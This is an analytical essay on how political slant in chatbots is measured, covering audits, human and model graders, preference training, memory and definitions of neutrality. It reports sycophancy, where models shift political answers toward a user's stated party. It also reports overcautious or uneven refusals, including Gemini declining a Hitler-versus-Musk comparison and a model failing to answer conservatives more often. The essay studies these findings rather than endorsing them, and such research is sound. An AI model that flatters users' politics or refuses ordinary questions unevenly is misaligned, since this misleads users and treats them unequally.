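To check the method, Rozado counted the same phrases in a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' politics by AllSides, a company that classifies media bias. This is good evidence that the phrases can order texts from left to right, but it doesn't show where the zero point should be, because adding the same amount to every outlet's score would leave the correlation unchanged.

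The zero point may be off. Rozado included two experimental models given extra training on partisan text. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican phrases. LeftwingGPT may be more extreme. Rozado also suggests that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case a text with no politics would score as Democratic. He calls this speculative, but his data could help settle it. If the outlets that AllSides rates as centrist also use more Democratic phrases, their average would make a better zero.

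Rozado used three other methods. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini label the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. He also had it rate how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures, and he gave the models the three quizzes. The chatbots leaned left by all four methods, so it is unlikely that a fault in any one method explains the leftward lean.

To combine the four results in one index, he converted each to a z-score, which gives a model's distance from the average of the models in standard deviations:

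z = (x − average) / standard deviation

Standardising puts word counts and quiz points on a common scale, but it also removes the zero point. Three models that are 2, 4 and 6 points left of centre get z-scores of −1.2, 0 and 1.2, and so do models that are 12, 14 and 16 points left. The index can therefore rank chatbots, but evidence that they lean left has to come from the separate methods.

### Readers from both parties

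Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let ordinary Americans decide what counted as neutral. In their study, which Hall described for Free Systems, participants saw competing models' anonymous answers to the same question and judged which way the answers leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 judgements.

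Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the study's 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Democrats thought it was milder. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the smallest. Models from xAI, the company behind Grok, had the second largest.

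The zero point in this study is an answer in which the average reader sees no slant, so it depends on who the readers are. If Republicans place an answer 4 points to the left and Democrats place it at 0, an evenly split panel puts it 2 points to the left, while a panel that is three-quarters Democratic puts it 1 point to the left. The separate results for Democrats are therefore more persuasive than the overall average, since Democrats have the least reason to complain of a left-wing slant. Free Systems reports that Democrats still saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models when the researchers repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025.

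The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers then saw less slant, especially Republicans, and rated the answers as better. The new answers more often contained words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance", so readers may have taken them for neutral just because they sounded cautious. Researchers could test this by adding the same cautious phrases to the original answers without changing the arguments. If the perceived slant fell just as much, the instruction would have improved the answers' tone more than their balance.

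OpenAI said it aims for neutrality. The three researchers replied in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they were assessing how users perceive the models and "not assess[ing] the motivations of AI companies".

Rozado and the American readers agree that most chatbots lean left, but they rank them almost in reverse. Rozado's index ranked an early Grok second least biased of 20 chatbots and two versions of Google's Gemini last. Different zero points can't explain the reversal, because nearly all the models were left of zero in both studies. Newer versions released between the studies may explain some of it. The studies also measured different things, and a model that writes warmly about Democratic politicians can still give both sides of an argument about the death penalty.

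### Both sides as the zero point

A June 2026 Washington Post analysis treated an answer as balanced if it gave arguments from both sides. The Post asked six models 30 political questions, told them to answer in no more than 30 words, and sorted the answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both.

The Decoder reported that 80 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70 percent of those from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro contained only left-leaning arguments. The same was true of 40 percent of the answers from Grok 4.3 and 50 percent of those from Gab's Arya, although both models have a right-wing reputation. Grok still gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on transgender rights that matched Musk's known views.

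The Decoder also says that Arya gave left-leaning arguments "twelve times more often" than right-leaning ones. Half of 30 answers is 15, which isn't a multiple of 12, so this probably means 12 more answers (15 against 3), not 12 times as many. Either result is surprising for a model that Brookings had found on the far right of two quizzes. Gab may have changed Arya in the meantime, or Arya's training may have led it to pick conservative options without changing much of what it writes when asked to argue. Brookings had already noted that the training seemed shallow, since Arya gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the quiz questions.

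In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic repeated the Post's test on two of the models. When the critic removed all the Post's instructions about length and style, GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell to 34 percent, so the prompt again affected the result. The critic also objected to the baseline. For some questions, the Post had counted a position that most Republicans reject as right-leaning, such as using the military to conquer new territory for its resources. A model that only argued against conquest was therefore counted as giving a left-only answer. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and this made it count as more balanced.

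The critic then kept only the questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5's left-only share fell to 15.8 percent. The filter is sensible because it uses public opinion to decide which disputes are real, but a test limited to those disputes can't detect a model that treats a minority view unfairly.

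The critic also applied two stricter standards to the same 95 answers from each model, using newer models as graders. The first was whether an answer preferred the left's arguments at all, even if it mentioned the right's. The second applied to the answer as a whole, including its evidence, framing and conclusion.

| Share of answers that count as slanted to the left | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
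|---|---|---|
| Only left-leaning arguments | 15.8% | 0% |
| Any preference for the left's arguments | 72.6% | 29.5% |
| Left of centre as a whole | 67.4% | 15.8% |

The critic concludes that the Post greatly exaggerated a real but moderate lean, and the table supports this. The table also shows why the Post's standard can be too lenient. One reader pointed out that a model could mention both sides every time, always choose the left-wing policy, and still pass as neutral.

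A test by the AI vendor Vetto ranked some of the same models very differently. It scored models on whether they kept their position and declined to endorse a side when a simulated user with strong views pressed them.

| Model | Left-only answers, Post's test | Pass rate, Vetto's test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 34% |

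Gemini ranks first in one test and last in the other, and this time newer versions can't explain the difference. The two results are still compatible, because a model may present both sides of an argument when a user first asks and then agree with the user who insists. Vetto's exact figures deserve some caution, since it sells its services and used a panel of four models as judges.

### Is an accurate model a biased one?

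On some questions the evidence strongly favors one answer, and many people would want a model to give that answer whichever party likes it. The LessWrong critic argues that a model that simply reports the research on climate change, vaccines or tariffs will often take positions that American politics treats as liberal. Most Republicans used to cite the evidence that tariffs do harm, but the party's position has moved, so a model that gave the same answer throughout would now be to the left of the party.

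A little algebra shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a share d of Democrats and a share r of Republicans accept a well-supported claim. A model that always affirms the claim is 1 − d away from the Democrats and 1 − r away from the Republicans, so it looks closer to the Democrats by

(1 − r) − (1 − d) = d − r

If 90 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans accept a true claim, a perfectly accurate model looks 40 points closer to the Democrats. Over a list of true claims, its apparent slant is the average of the Democratic acceptance rate minus the Republican rate.

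That average depends only on which claims the auditor put on the list. Suppose the list has 20 true claims, and the parties differ by 40 points in how likely they are to accept each one. If Democrats are likelier to accept 15 of them, an accurate model appears to lean 20 points towards the Democrats. If Republicans are likelier to accept 15, the same model appears to lean 20 points towards the Republicans. So defenders of the models are right that accuracy can look like slant, and critics are right that someone can create a slant by choosing which facts to ask about. A model can also create one by choosing which facts to mention.

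Critics also distrust the people who decide what is well supported. Hall, in Free Systems, warns against an "'expert'-driven monoculture" around what counts as evidence, and told Harrison that some of today's facts may not be facts tomorrow. These concerns are a good reason for a company to publish which questions its models treat as settled and why, but they don't justify treating every claim as open, and Hall doesn't say they do. He recalls that in 2024 Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk posting memes had done more harm to society.

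Some evidence suggests that training a system to value truth can itself give it a political slant. The LessWrong critic cites a 2024 study in which Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained models to score statements for truthfulness. These models also tended to score left-leaning political statements higher. The effect was strong for climate and energy, where facts matter a great deal, but also for labour unions, where much of the argument is about values. It was weak or reversed for taxes and the death penalty. If the facts simply favoured one party, we would not expect this mixture of results.

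Accuracy is a defence only where the question is factual. Economists may agree that a tariff raises prices, but voters can still disagree about whether domestic factories are worth the higher prices. A model that concludes from the price rise alone that tariffs are bad has added a value judgement. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolishing the death penalty because "human life is always valuable". The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. It made almost no factual claims, so checking its facts would not have revealed the problem.

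Most of the topics in that study concern values, so facts seen as liberal can't explain much of the slant that readers saw. Such facts could explain more of the Post's results. The Decoder objects that right-leaning positions on some of the Post's topics conflict with scientific consensus, and that a model would have to play down the facts to defend them. Auditors could avoid much of this dispute by scoring factual questions for accuracy and value questions for balance. They would still have to defend how they classified the questions, and Hall suspects that some readers will see bias in a model that only gives them the facts, which he and his colleagues plan to test.

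### Can a language model be the judge?

Surveys of thousands of people are expensive, so companies increasingly rely on model graders. Slant is then measured against whatever the grader rates as unbiased. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether six models had helped the two sides equally well in 1,350 paired prompts. It gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 percent and Grok 4 96 percent, slightly above the two Claude models (95 and 94). OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

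Anthropic also tried other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of individual judgements and with another Claude model on 94 percent. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that models are more consistent than people.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because most answers passed. The six scores average about 90 percent, and two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Consistent grades can also be inaccurate, since two models that learned from much the same text could share a lean and agree about everything.

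When graders disagree, it is often because their standards differ. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the Claude and GPT-5 graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer was polite but said little more than that the issue was complex. Claude rejected such pairs because only one side had received real help.

Graders do much better with a concrete rule. In the LessWrong replication, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the Post's 180 answers into left-only, right-only and both, and matched the newspaper's labels on 178. Claude Fable 5 initially agreed with only 85 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's labels on new answers. In most of the disagreements, the answer mentioned a right-leaning idea but gave it little credence, and Fable tended to count such answers as "both".

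There is also direct evidence that graders can have a political lean. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles and 2 percent of far-right ones. Grading neutral text as left-leaning would exaggerate a left-wing slant, whereas people usually worry that a left-leaning grader will hide one by mistaking left-wing text for neutral.

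If GPT-4o-mini shared this tendency, two of Rozado's four methods overstated how far left the chatbots were. This would not affect his counts of phrases from Congress, which needed no grader and also showed a left lean. We can therefore be more confident that the chatbots leaned left than about how far.

A grader's agreement with people matters more than its agreement with other models, but Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models' ratings of slant often differed from those of the Americans in their study. In 2025, Hall told Harrison that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately, though newer models may be better at it.

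An overall agreement rate could also hide a partisan difference. Suppose a grader matches 95 percent of Democrats' judgements and 65 percent of Republicans'. With equal numbers of each, its overall rate is 80 percent, which sounds respectable, but Republicans would have good reason to reject the grader. Anthropic's post does not break its human raters down by party. A company could get this breakdown cheaply by having a few hundred people from each party rate a sample of the answers.

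This matters more as scores approach the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from an automated news site, reports that Opus 5.5 and two smaller Claude models scored 99 percent on Anthropic's own evaluation before the midterms. The site also ran 36 pairs of prompts and had another company's model judge them. The two Claude models it tested passed between 34 and 36. Even a perfect 36 would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 8 percent, so the test is too small to confirm the 99 percent figure.

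There do not yet seem to be comparable results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4. If they also score 99 percent, the evaluation will no longer distinguish them, and any remaining slant will be of a kind that the grader misses or the prompts do not bring out. Hall suggests periodically surveying small groups of users and training graders on their ratings. Such a grader could give separate scores for how an answer would look to a Democrat and to a Republican, without anyone having to agree on a single zero point first.

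## Do language models take on the politics of their users?

Most audits of language models don't tell the model who is asking. Real users reveal a good deal about themselves, and companies train their models partly on people's ratings (preference training), so a slant could come from users as well as developers. Users could shape a model's politics in three ways, each with a rough parallel in email: through those ratings, through what they say in a conversation, and through what a chatbot remembers about them afterwards.

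| Influence on the model | Closest parallel in email | Where the parallel fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings used in preference training | Complaints pooled from all users | The company decides whose ratings to use and how to balance them |
| What a user says in a conversation | Marking or rescuing a message | The model changes the text itself, and the user may not have meant to ask for that |
| What a chatbot remembers between conversations | A user's contact list and past choices | Users can look in their spam folder, but cannot see the answer they would have got without the history |

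### How ratings become a score

In preference training, developers typically use raters' choices between pairs of answers to fit a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a numerical score. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gives the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and the probabilities depend only on the difference between them. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 60 percent of raters prefer a left-leaning answer to a right-leaning one, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

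The developers then train the language model to write answers that score well, without letting it move too far from what it would have written before. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × r) / Z

β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the left-leaning and right-leaning answers were equally likely at first. With β at 1, the model gives the left-leaning answer 60 percent of the time, as the raters would, but with β at 5 the figure rises to 88 percent. A modest majority among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, much as a small difference in complaints can put two campaigns' mail in different folders.

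### Do the raters put the slant there?

Early evidence suggested that language models might take on their users' politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three published reward models trained on ordinary human preferences, and their own models trained on truthfulness. Across 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, all three published models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. But GPT-3.5 wrote the pairs, so the two sides may have differed in more than their politics.

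Elle later compared seven reward models with Americans' answers to Pew surveys and found that the models best matched Southerners with less formal education, whereas Santurkar's team had found OpenAI's models closest to educated liberals. The two findings may be compatible. Elle converted each model's scores into probabilities for the survey options. If the scores barely differ, the probabilities are nearly equal and will resemble the answers of any group whose opinions are mixed. A reward model could therefore favour left-leaning statements slightly but consistently and still match such a group. Elle also found that groups with more extreme ideologies were among the worst matches, which fits this explanation.

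Raters don't fully determine what a reward model learns. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. Among answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the first gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the second to versions of "Freedom". The researchers found similar differences when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Love and freedom are not party positions, but the experiment shows that values can come from the text a model was trained on before anyone rated its answers.

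In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for political values in the publicly available training data of the language model OLMo 3. They used other language models to classify samples from each stage of training.

| Training stage of OLMo 3 | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| Main body of text | 1.77 |
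| Smaller, filtered body of text | 1.66 |
| Example conversations to imitate | 6.28 |
| Preference data | 4.46 |

The preference data were more lopsided than the general text, but only 2.3 percent of them leaned either way. The example conversations, which involve no ratings, were even more lopsided. OLMo 3 also leaned in the same directions before it was trained on either. Preference training therefore probably strengthened an existing lean instead of creating one, though other companies' models may differ.

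The instructions that raters follow could also matter. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness correlate strongly with liberal principles. If so, a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still produce a left-leaning model by applying those aims faithfully. But companies can define harm in more than one way, so calling the bias inevitable seems too strong.

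### One model, two audiences

A more direct test is to change only the politics of the people giving feedback. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on feedback from simulated users, who were 90 percent Democrats for one copy and 90 percent Republicans for the other. Each user preferred the answer most popular with their party in Pew's surveys.

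The researchers then asked both copies of each model 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies of a small Qwen model disagreed on 41 percent of the questions, compared with 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-OSS and 12 percent for Mistral. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave more Democratic answers on average. The Qwen copies also diverged on whole areas of policy that the researchers had left out of the training.

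Some of the disagreement may be chance, because the researchers did not train pairs of copies on the same feedback for comparison. Training can also change political answers for reasons that have little to do with anyone's politics. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained a model to prefer either coastal or Southern sports teams. Its political answers changed substantially but did not clearly move left or right. The consistent direction in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues is therefore better evidence than the 41 percent.

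The simulated audiences were also much more one-sided than real ones are likely to be. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, Democrats chose Claude more often than Republicans did, and Grok less often, by 10 to 20 percentage points. With only two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 20-point gap could give each model an audience split 60 to 40.

Still, the experiment makes it more plausible that Gmail and Yahoo leaned opposite ways in 2020 because their users complained about different senders. It also suggests a way to prevent such a split in language models. When the researchers replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population, the share of questions on which two copies disagreed fell from 32 to 4 percent. That result comes from a single run with a very small model. Shared feedback also makes models more alike but not necessarily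 neutral, since they could all acquire the same slant.

### Sycophancy and fixed slant

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. Preference training can encourage it if raters prefer answers that agree with them and the prompts reveal their views. The reward model may then learn to reward agreement instead of any particular position.

Törnberg and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback from simulated users, labelling each user's party. Afterwards, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, while Qwen did so for 3 to 4 percent. So a company can't rule out political sycophancy just by balancing its raters.

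A fixed slant is the same for every user. To separate the two, we can write the position of an answer as

position = s + m × u

where s is the fixed slant and m is how far the model moves towards the user. The user's apparent politics, u, is −1 for a Democrat, 1 for a Republican and 0 if the model has nothing to go on. Suppose Model A has no fixed slant but moves 10 points towards each user's side, while Model B is always 5 points to the left.

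| Invented example (negative numbers are left) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blank account | 0 | −5 |
| Democratic user | −10 | −5 |
| Republican user | +10 | −5 |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | 0 | −5 |
| Gap between the two users' answers | 20 | 0 |

Model A looks perfectly neutral in a blank account and on average, but its answers to Democrats and Republicans are 20 points apart. Model B looks worse in an ordinary audit, although it gives everyone the same answers. Model A's average also depends on who uses it. If 70 percent of its users were Democrats, its average would be 4 points to the left, even though the model hadn't changed.

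The 20-point gap is the same wherever the auditor puts the zero point, which makes sycophancy easier to establish than a fixed slant.

### What happens when users state their politics

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 500 of Pew's most partisan questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some runs, they began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

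| Who is asking | Questions on which the six models' answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

If half of a model's users introduced themselves in one of these ways and half in the other, its answers would be closer to Democrats' on 50 to 68 percent of questions. Audits normally report the result for an anonymous user, which leans further left.

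Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models treat an anonymous question as coming from a left-leaning academic. In the formula, u would then not be 0 for a blank account. If Model A treated a blank account as halfway to a Democrat, its answer to that account would be 5 points to the left, and an auditor could not tell it from Model B.

To test their explanation, the researchers asked the models which option the person asking wanted to hear. When the question was anonymous, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. But a model might name its own preferred answer when it has no information about the user. The researchers also tried introducing the user as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American. None of these descriptions moved the answers by more than 0.035 on the researchers'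 distance scale, whereas introducing the user as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. If most of the left lean came from models answering as if an academic were asking, describing the user as a retiree should have reduced it more. I find the evidence for sycophancy convincing, but not yet this explanation of the anonymous result.

Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the introductory sentence may also work partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) also tested less direct hints, asking ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, questions on ten political topics in the US, Britain and Australia.

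When a short biography stated the user's ideology, the answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6) on a five-point scale. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. The researchers had to leave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite out of this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the prompts. It failed to answer conservatives more often than it failed to answer liberals, which is a difference in treatment that an average of the answers would hide.

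Changing only a question's word choice, such as asking about "illegal immigrants" instead of "undocumented migrants", also moved answers by 0.74 points on average. In multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides between the two wordings 20.9 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so less than 1 percent of the time. Adding a political premise moved answers more, by 1.14 points, but a premise changes what the question claims, and a model may reasonably respond to that.

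These two studies disagree about which side moves models more. Törnberg and Schimmel found that a conservative introduction had far more effect than a progressive one. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that liberal wording and premises moved answers about three times as far from the models' usual position as conservative ones did. The studies used different hints and measured from different starting points. How the two shifts compare depends heavily on the starting point, so it is safer to quote the gap between the answers that the two sides receive, which does not.

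A model's sycophancy also depends on what the user reveals. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models either a description of the user's political group or an opinion with no group attached. The models that moved most in response to group descriptions tended to move least in response to opinions. On a scale from −10 to 10, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 gave answers 15.8 points apart when users were described as belonging to opposite political sides, but it moved slightly away from stated opinions. For Llama 3.3, the gap was 4.6 points for group descriptions and 10.3 for opinions.

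When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right, responding to the user's group rather than the user's opinion. The effects are probably larger than in ordinary chats, because the prompt told the models they were writing for a user with that background, which encourages them to tailor the answer.

All three studies tested single answers, so they would miss any sycophancy that builds up over a long conversation. *PoliticsBench* (2026) offers some evidence against a general drift. Over four stages of role-play, none of eight models moved more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale. But these are averages over 20 scenarios, so movements in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

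### What a chatbot remembers

Few studies compare a chatbot's political answers with and without a user's history. The best evidence from real conversations comes from Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, then generated political explanations with and without each student's history. The students rated how well the explanations reflected their own views.

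The history mattered only when the model could infer the student's politics from it. GPT-4.1 Mini did this at least somewhat accurately for 71 percent of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45 percent. In those cases the ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale. The effect is modest, and the group was small, with only 11 conservatives. In a separate test on personal advice, adding a summary of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro much more agreeable but did not significantly change GPT-5.1, which suggests that the effect of memory varies widely.

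Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested ChatGPT's built-in memory. They gave new accounts Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, either by chatting until ChatGPT stored the views or by typing them into its settings. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. When asked how to improve America, ChatGPT suggested border barriers if the settings contained Republican views, while its suggestions for an account with no added views included green infrastructure.

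The blank account's answers shared more words with the Democratic accounts' answers (an overlap of 0.31 to 0.32, where 1 means identical vocabulary) than with the Republican accounts' answers (0.25 to 0.26). However, the two sets of Republican answers overlapped by only 0.23, less than either set overlapped with the blank account's answers. Such small differences between the parties could easily be due to chance, and the study mostly used one answer per question.

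The study's account of how ChatGPT stored the views may be more revealing. ChatGPT saved support for diversity programs after a single message, but it argued against the opposite view for 20 messages and saved that view only when the researchers told it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) likewise found that ChatGPT, more than its users, determines what goes into its memory. If ChatGPT stores one side's views more readily, its later answers would adapt more to that side's users, but a single pair of accounts can't establish that it does.

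*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) is the largest comparison of real accounts with blank ones, but it included no political prompts. The researchers had 800 people paste the same prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93 percent of answers without a user account and 35 percent of answers in real accounts. Some of that difference may come from the apps' hidden instructions, since the researchers sent the prompts without a user account through the API.

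An audit with blank accounts can therefore measure the political bias a model gets from training, but not what memory adds. It cannot show how much the answers a Democrat and a Republican get to the same question differ. It also cannot show what the average user sees, because that depends on how many users belong to each party and how much the chatbot has stored about them. The Princeton study in which 160 voters questioned ChatGPT from their own accounts showed that testing with real histories is practical. Asking each voter's question several times in both the voter's account and a blank one would separate the effect of the history from ordinary variation between answers.

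## What would it mean for a language model to be neutral?

A chatbot that remembers its users may give a Democrat and a Republican different answers about immigration. The studies of sycophancy treat this as a fault, but *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) lists it among eight ways to approximate neutrality, and compares it to a therapist who stays neutral by repeating a patient's thoughts. Definitions of a neutral model conflict much as the five standards for spam filters do. A model also raises a problem that filters don't, because it writes text instead of sorting what campaigns have written.

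### Five definitions

In the simplest sense, a neutral model does not take sides. It can decline a political question, or describe the dispute without saying who is right. One reason to want this is that many people use the same few models, so even a slight bias could reach many voters at once, and nobody elected the companies responsible for it. Users can also easily recognise a refusal. But Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing can do harm, for example by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. Changing the subject can also favour one side. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model answers that they now get 30 percent, the user may take this as support for 30 percent.

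Another definition compares requests instead of judging single answers. If a user swaps the parties in a request, the model should help just as much as before. Nobody then has to say where the centre of politics lies, and outsiders can test the model by sending both versions. Fisher and colleagues propose something similar, which they call uniform neutrality and write as

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M is the model's answer to request x, and K and L are two sets of facts about the request's background, such as who is asking. The formula compares the answers two people get when they send the same request. But the researchers also say that a model should express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. That test changes the request itself, so it is fair only if questions about the two presidents deserve similar answers, and people disagree about whether they do. A model could also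 pass this test by flattering both.

Journalists and encyclopedia editors often give each view space in proportion to its support, or to the evidence for it. This keeps a fringe theory from filling half the page and shows readers how opinion divides. The result depends on whose support counts. Suppose 60 percent of the public and 90 percent of specialists favour a policy. In a 1,000-word overview, its opponents would get 400 words if space followed public support, 100 if it followed specialist support, and 500 if both sides got equal space. Fisher and colleagues instead ask for all "reasonable" viewpoints, which avoids calculating shares but still requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. They take the term from the philosopher John Rawls, who left it vague on purpose.

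Neutrality could instead mean following the evidence, even when the answer favors one party. Someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe needs a correct answer more than a balanced one, whichever party they support. This definition does not help with questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal. An accurate model can also look slanted when the parties disagree about the facts.

A model might also count as neutral if it does whatever its user asks, as a word processor does. A student preparing for a debate could then get the strongest case for the assigned side without a lecture on the other. This approach respects users' choices, and the company doesn't have to decide what balance means. But it works badly when the user hasn't chosen a slant. Someone who mentions being conservative while asking about taxes may want the facts rather than a conservative's answer. Fisher and colleagues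 also cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views, so user satisfaction is poor evidence of neutrality.

### One pair of requests, several verdicts

eWeek's *Anthropic* illustrates Anthropic's test with a pair of requests about the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law that Democrats passed in 2010. One user asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare.

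| Invented responses to the pair | Takes no side in either answer | Treats both requests alike | Does what each user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines both | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives both users the same overview of the debate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writes two equally strong essays | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writes an essay for the law's supporter and an overview for its critic | No | No | Only for the supporter |

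No response could pass all three tests, because each user has asked for one side. Accuracy doesn't settle the matter, since a truthful essay could be written for either side. The law helped millions of people get insurance, and some people who bought their own coverage paid more afterwards.

A model that declines both requests treats the two sides identically, and someone worried about machines persuading voters might prefer that. But OpenAI counts a refusal without good reason as a form of political bias, and Anthropic looks for helpful answers to both requests.

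The verdicts change again when the evidence strongly favors one side. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and another asks for an essay arguing that it isn't. If the model writes two equally persuasive essays, it treats the requests alike and does what both users asked, but the second essay has to mislead its readers. If the model adds corrections only to the second essay, it stays accurate but no longer gives both users equally strong support. If it gives each view space in proportion to the evidence, both answers include only a few lines of the doubters' case, and neither user gets the essay they asked for.

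An auditor can avoid this problem by using only pairs in which both sides have a reasonable case. But then the definition of neutrality depends largely on which pairs the auditor chooses. For example, an auditor can treat the climate question as settled by leaving that pair out, or as open by including it and demanding equal essays.

### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no model can be fully neutral, for reasons of both theory and engineering. A model that avoids the left and the right may end up with moderate views, which are also a political position. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Nobody can fully check whether a model is neutral, because a developer's intentions are hidden and the consequences of an answer are uncertain. On the engineering side, the training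 text and the people who rate answers have political leanings. Models also choose words partly at random, so one that was neutral on average could still give a particular user a biased answer.

These arguments count against different definitions of neutrality, and most of them leave at least one definition unaffected. A model can describe left-wing and right-wing views without endorsing moderate ones. If a model's silence about two candidates helps the one who is leading, its effects are unequal, but it has still treated both alike. Hidden intentions are a problem for a definition based on intent, but anyone can test for equal treatment by sending a model paired requests and comparing the answers.

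The dependence on values is harder to avoid. In a section on alternative views, Fisher and colleagues concede that a limited form of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. This form requires that political principles not rest on the claim that one idea of the good life is better than others.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) accepts that the different senses of neutrality conflict but argues that this need not delay the development of responsible AI. It cites Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and considered only the last "undoubtedly impossible", because institutions such as schools inevitably favour some ways of life. The paper disagrees with Fisher and colleagues less than their title suggests, since both papers rely on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

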